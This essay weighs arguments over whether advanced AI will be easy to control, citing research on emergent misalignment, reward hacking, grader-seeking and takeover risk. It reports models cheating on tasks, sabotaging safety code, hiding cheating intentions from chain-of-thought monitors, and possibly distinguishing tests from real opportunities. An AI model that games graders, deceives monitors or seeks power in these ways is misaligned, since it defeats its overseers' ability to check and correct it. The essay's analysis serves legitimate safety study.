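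METR's tests also partly support Pope on the judge C. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speedup on several measures to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

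### Small datasets with wide effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a small amount of bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The wider misalignment did not appear when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

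Later experiments strengthened the effect and found a remedy. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training models on data such as bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) restored a model's alignment by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026) told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still misalign a small research model. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

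These results count against Pope's premise that training mainly affects similar behavior in similar situations, because training on code and medicine changed answers about human freedom. His statement about random subsets of a huge collection may still be true, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that selects or writes its own data. The ease of the repair supports his view, provided that developers notice the problem. Yudkowsky, usually a pessimist, saw possible good news in the original result, because it suggested that very different good behaviors are linked inside the model.

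### Reinforcement learning and cheating

Pope's list of advances did not include large-scale reinforcement learning on coding and reasoning, which has since become central to AI development. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested something close to one of his pairings of a capability advance with an alignment technique. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of runs. RLHF then made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the wider misalignment. The capability advance interfered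 substantially with the alignment technique, though the researchers had set up the conditions for this and found a fairly simple fix.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how a model's motives change during training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. Mowshowitz predicted this about M and C, although the study doesn't show how much safety training would have helped.

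The security company Gray Swan measured cheating in models that the public can use. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from December 2026, covers 25 scenarios in which AI agents could cheat on a task:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

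One of the most capable models available has the lowest cheating rate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment simply gets worse as capability rises. This fits the view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next* that models cheat less than one would expect from reinforcement learning and that each release seems to reduce the problem. But a model that cared mainly about its grader would also behave well when it expected to be caught, so a low cheating rate is weaker evidence about its motives. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes output on very hard tasks, where people are least able to check the work, as often extremely misleading, though without clear, deliberate lies.

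Mowshowitz discussed this difficulty with reinforcement learning in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). OpenAI researchers had found that they could catch a model cheating by reading its chain of thought. When they trained the model with a penalty for thoughts about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often cheated anyway. Mowshowitz concluded that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the method they use to monitor it, because training on that method teaches the model to defeat it. The experiment supports his earlier claim that M learns to exploit C, but his rule also implies that developers can keep a useful check on their models if they are disciplined enough to leave it out of training.

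In his 2025 LessWrong review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argued that whether alignment holds depends on how autonomously an AI learns. He described a learning process that generates ideas, selects the good ones and keeps building on them without a fixed limit. Humans can do this by themselves. In a 2023 comment on Pope's post, Byrnes noted that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, could too, but language models could not. An AI that learns this way can discover ideas and options that its developers never considered in training, so its values have to carry over to situations nobody checked. The optimists' case is stronger for an AI that depends on human data and regular human correction.

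Current reinforcement learning falls between these cases. Models generate the attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones, but people still decide much of what the models practice and what counts as success. If AIs took over those decisions, their learning would be much closer to the kind that worries Byrnes.

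## The essay "AI is easy to control" and Zvi's answer

Pope's post on evolution argued only that a fast takeoff would not by itself break alignment. In "AI is easy to control", he and Belrose made a much broader argument. They expect people to be able to control even superhuman AI, and they think it will be easy to give AIs our values in case that control is incomplete.

### Why Pope and Belrose expect control to be easy

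Pope and Belrose compared training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't rewire a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. They wrote that this works strikingly well, since most people absorb the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. But it is unreliable, and children often do the opposite of what their parents tell them. If we could observe and modify everything in a brain, we could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce the behavior we want. They argued that AI developers can already do this because they have white-box access to their networks, meaning they can read and change the parameters directly, as stochastic gradient descent does.

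One of Pope and Belrose's examples is an AI that is secretly planning to kill its developers. The planning uses circuitry that could be improving the AI's performance, so they expect SGD to repurpose that circuitry.

Developers also control everything an AI sees. They can put it in a simulated situation, alter something inside it, watch what it does, and reset its memory so that it can't adapt to the test. Psychologists can't do this with people, so Pope and Belrose expect research on controlling AIs to advance faster than research on controlling humans. They also expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, even when they are very capable.

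Pope and Belrose argued that values must be fairly simple, because almost everyone in a society understands and shares them and children have to learn them within a few years. Science, by contrast, can become ever more complex because specialists each learn a part of it. Pope and Belrose added that language models can already judge the morality of complex actions. They concluded that an AI would learn morality early, and that a moral AI would want to help us keep it moral as it became more powerful.

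Pope and Belrose argue that people can correct an AI under their control, and that an AI not fully under human control should still have values that lead it to treat people well. Given these two safeguards, they put the remaining risk of extinction at about 1%.

### Mowshowitz's short reply

In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz declined to rebut the essay point by point, but he granted that it cited "some marginal reasons to be more hopeful" than if those reasons did not exist. He objected to its extreme confidence, but thought making real arguments like these was far better than attacking people personally. He also agreed that if the 1% risk figure was accurate, the risk would be acceptable given the alternatives.

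He pointed readers to Byrnes and Soares for the technical objections. He mostly agreed with Byrnes's long response and found Soares's short one helpful, though he regretted that it had caused further animosity.

### What "white box" means

Soares had only skimmed the essay before he wrote *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He took the white-box claim to be about understanding, and replied that there is a huge gap between having a network's parameters and knowing what goes on inside it. He expected researchers to close this gap eventually, but thought they would learn to make AI more capable before they learned to align it. For instance, they might notice that a network was doing the same work twice and switch to a more efficient design.

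Pope answered that Soares had completely misunderstood. He and Belrose used "white box" to mean the kind of optimization that SGD does, which gives much finer control than rewarding a creature from outside. He wrote that this is true even if the person running SGD has no idea how the network works.

Byrnes was tired of arguing about the term and proposed two statements that he hoped everyone could accept. Developers can see and adjust every parameter of a language model. But a satisfying explanation of why the model wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work. He didn't think either fact alone was enough to make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

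Pope's clarification answers Soares's objection, but white-box optimization gives developers fine control only over what they can score. Mikhail Samin, who runs a website advocating an AI moratorium, made this point about the murder plot in *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*. He argued that an AI with goals unrelated to human welfare could understand that it needed a high score for now, and get one. SGD would make it better at scoring well but would not tend to change its goals.

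Whether SGD removes a hidden goal therefore depends on how much the goal hurts the AI's performance in training. An AI that spends much of its capacity on plotting during training should perform worse than one that does not. But a goal that the AI rarely thinks about until it has a chance to act might barely affect its performance.

Some bad goals could even improve the score. A LessWrong commenter who accepted much of the essay, including the advantages of white-box access, still worried that what looks good to human evaluators can differ from what they want. An AI trained on their judgments might learn to make subtle errors that trick them into scoring it too highly. The 2026 experiments on o3, in which later versions sided more with their grader, make this worry more concrete.

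Samin's reasoning resembles a counting argument. In the simplest version, a great many goals would produce good behavior in training and only a few of them are what the developers intended, so training will probably produce a wrong one. Belrose and Pope attacked this argument in a 2024 essay, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". They pointed out that there are also far more ways for a network to memorize its training examples and fail on new ones than to learn the underlying pattern, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. SGD finds some solutions much more readily than others, so counting solutions reveals little about which one it will find. This is a strong reply to the simple version, but it leaves open whether SGD tends to find the goals that developers want.

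### Knowing human values and caring about them

In his quick take, Soares also accused Pope and Belrose of a very common confusion. He wrote that nobody disputed that AI would be able to figure out what humans want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. He imagined an AI trained on a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it could think just like him. It might then use von Neumann's habits of mind to notice that it wasn't human and that strange beings were trying to use it. Before helping them, it would ask what it really wanted, and its answer might differ from von Neumann's.

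Pope replied that the essay's argument was about the order in which an AI learns things. He thinks human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions. So on any natural path to greater ability, he wrote, an AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilization by itself.

This is a better argument than the one Soares attacked, because it at least gives a reason why an AI would care. But "what my evaluators will approve of" may be just as easy to learn and connect to decisions, and during training it would usually lead to the same actions. Samin also doubted that early values would last. He argued that as SGD finds more general ways to solve problems, nothing makes it carry over the goals that the older, messier methods served. The experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's wider behavior suggest that good values learned early can at least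 be fragile.

The evidence from children is weaker than it looks. Byrnes thinks people are kind mainly because of evolved drives, and only secondarily because of how their parents raised them. He guesses that the drives related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He asked why a simple solution should reassure us when we don't have it. He also noted that RLHF learns the preferences of adults, which are different from these drives. He was open to the idea that it learns those preferences well, and thought Pope and Belrose should have argued for that directly.

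### Tests, later generations and other kinds of AI

Soares did not expect simulations to fool an advanced AI for long, because there are many ways to tell a simulated opportunity from a real one. Developers would have to rely on a theory of how the AI would behave when it first had a real chance to overpower people. He noted that first theories often fail outside the conditions in which scientists tested them. Even Newton's mechanics, which had passed many tests, proved wrong at high energies. Physicists could correct it, but he thought nobody would survive to correct a failed theory of the AI's behavior.

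The plan to have each generation of AIs control the next has a similar weakness. One LessWrong commenter thought it would work if each generation could ensure that the next was truly aligned. Developers might achieve only something less, such as monitoring an AI closely enough to get useful work from it without a catastrophe. That weaker control would not extend indefinitely to later generations, because the AIs might behave well only until their work became too difficult for people to check. The commenter still thought that AIs at about human level could greatly speed up safety research, which might produce better methods in time.

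Byrnes's most far-reaching technical objection was that the essay treated the properties of language models as evidence about all future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains. A person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed, so controlling what a brain-like AI sees would not control much of what it learns. It would also keep changing as it learned, so the results of an experiment on Monday might not apply on Tuesday. And people can harbor a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to say in advance that they would disavow the essay if future AI turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way.

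Belrose "flatly" denied that the case depended on language models. She thought it would hold for almost any system that developers align with white-box optimization. They could let an AI keep learning in different environments and study the results. They could also interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. She added that if continual learning made an AI unstable, this should damage its abilities as well as its alignment, so developers would have a reason to fix the instability.

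Her answer works for an AI whose learning people can pause and inspect. It is less convincing for one that learns for long periods in the outside world, because its developers cannot test it in advance on everything it will encounter. An AI might also explain itself in human language without describing what drives its decisions.

### Why Mowshowitz thinks control is not enough

In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz also argued that even if Pope and Belrose were right that AI is easy to control, that alone would not justify a figure as low as 1%, because people would still have to send the AIs "on wise paths" and find a stable equilibrium.

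Mowshowitz expects competition to prevent this. People and organizations that put their AIs in charge of more and more decisions would beat those that held back. The AIs would then compete with one another, and those that happened to focus on gaining resources and power, and on copying themselves, would multiply and get better at it. Eventually humans would die out. He thinks we could avoid that outcome only through deliberate effort. In his view, letting technology run its course has worked so far because humans were the most powerful optimizers, and it will stop working when they no longer are.

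Byrnes reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He thought a catastrophic takeover was likely even if the control problem had an easy solution, because some people would not use it. Many people badly want something, such as winning a war or making money, and might build an AI that wants it just as badly. Others might think it wrong to create AIs that exist only to serve, or might want to see what happens.

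Pope and Belrose had written that future AIs' emotions and desires would deserve serious ethical consideration, so Mowshowitz was unfair to complain that Belrose seemed fully confident there would be no ethical problem with how people treat AIs. But their statement also gives some support to Byrnes's prediction that people will want to give AIs more independence.

In discussing models that malicious people train or modify, Belrose remarked that some misaligned AIs were always going to exist. Mowshowitz objected most strongly to this remark. He asked what she thought would happen once misaligned superintelligences were free to act, and whether the response then would be any less intrusive than the preventive measures she associated with tyranny. He could not see how anyone could give such a world a 99% chance of survival, even if everyone had free access to a complete solution to alignment.

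The remark he quoted did not mention superintelligence, but Belrose's answer to Byrnes shows how she would defend it. She wrote that good humans have kept dangerous ones more or less under control for millennia, so good AIs should be able to do the same with rogue AIs. She weakly expected defense to have the advantage over attack, mainly because power would become more centralized. A reader asked whether the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans showed that "more or less" was not good enough.

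Belrose's precedent is about humans restraining other humans of roughly equal intelligence. If AIs did the policing, people would depend on those AIs to remain good, so her defense relies heavily on the essay's claim about values. It also conflicts somewhat with her fear of tyranny, since she expects centralized power to provide much of the protection. Mowshowitz's argument is incomplete too, because he did not explain why AIs that people actually control would be free to copy themselves and seek power, or how strong the competitive pressure would have to be to make their owners allow it.

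### How much has to go right for a 1% risk

Mowshowitz could see how someone might reach 1% by assigning almost no risk to every step, but he thought this would take at least one optimistic assumption that Belrose had not mentioned. To see how demanding this is, consider an invented example in which survival requires five independent things: developers can control their AIs, the AIs acquire good values, the people in charge choose wisely, competition does not push those people aside, and someone contains the rogue AIs.

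| Chance that each step goes right | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 99.8% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 22.6% |
| 90% | 41.0% |

The calculation is a little unfair to Pope and Belrose, who treat values as a backup for control. If control and good values each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time. But the two are probably not independent, because both rely on training working as intended. If values also failed in half the cases where control did, the risk would be 5%, not counting the risks from bad choices, competition or rogue AIs.

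Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead in either direction. Mowshowitz complained that people who put the risk far below 1% demand an exact story of how disaster would happen, then multiply the probabilities of its steps. This makes disaster look unlikely because every step has to occur. The table makes survival look unlikely for the same reason.

Belrose told Byrnes that the 1% figure excluded "misuse-flavored failure modes", so it leaves out at least some of the cases Byrnes had in mind, in which people deliberately build dangerous AIs. Mowshowitz treated the figure as a 99% chance of survival overall, which is a much stronger claim than Belrose was making.

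Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz discussed in the same issue, thought there were already several ideas for controlling advanced AI. Mowshowitz read him as essentially endorsing what Pope and Belrose had written. Critch gave only a 10% chance of losing control of the first advanced AI, but an 85% chance of doom, because he expected people to handle their new power badly. Even if every loss of control ended in doom, his figures would imply about an 83% chance of doom if people kept control of the first AI.

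Estimates of the chance of doom have not converged since then. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researcher Yann LeCun called any number a wild guess but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.
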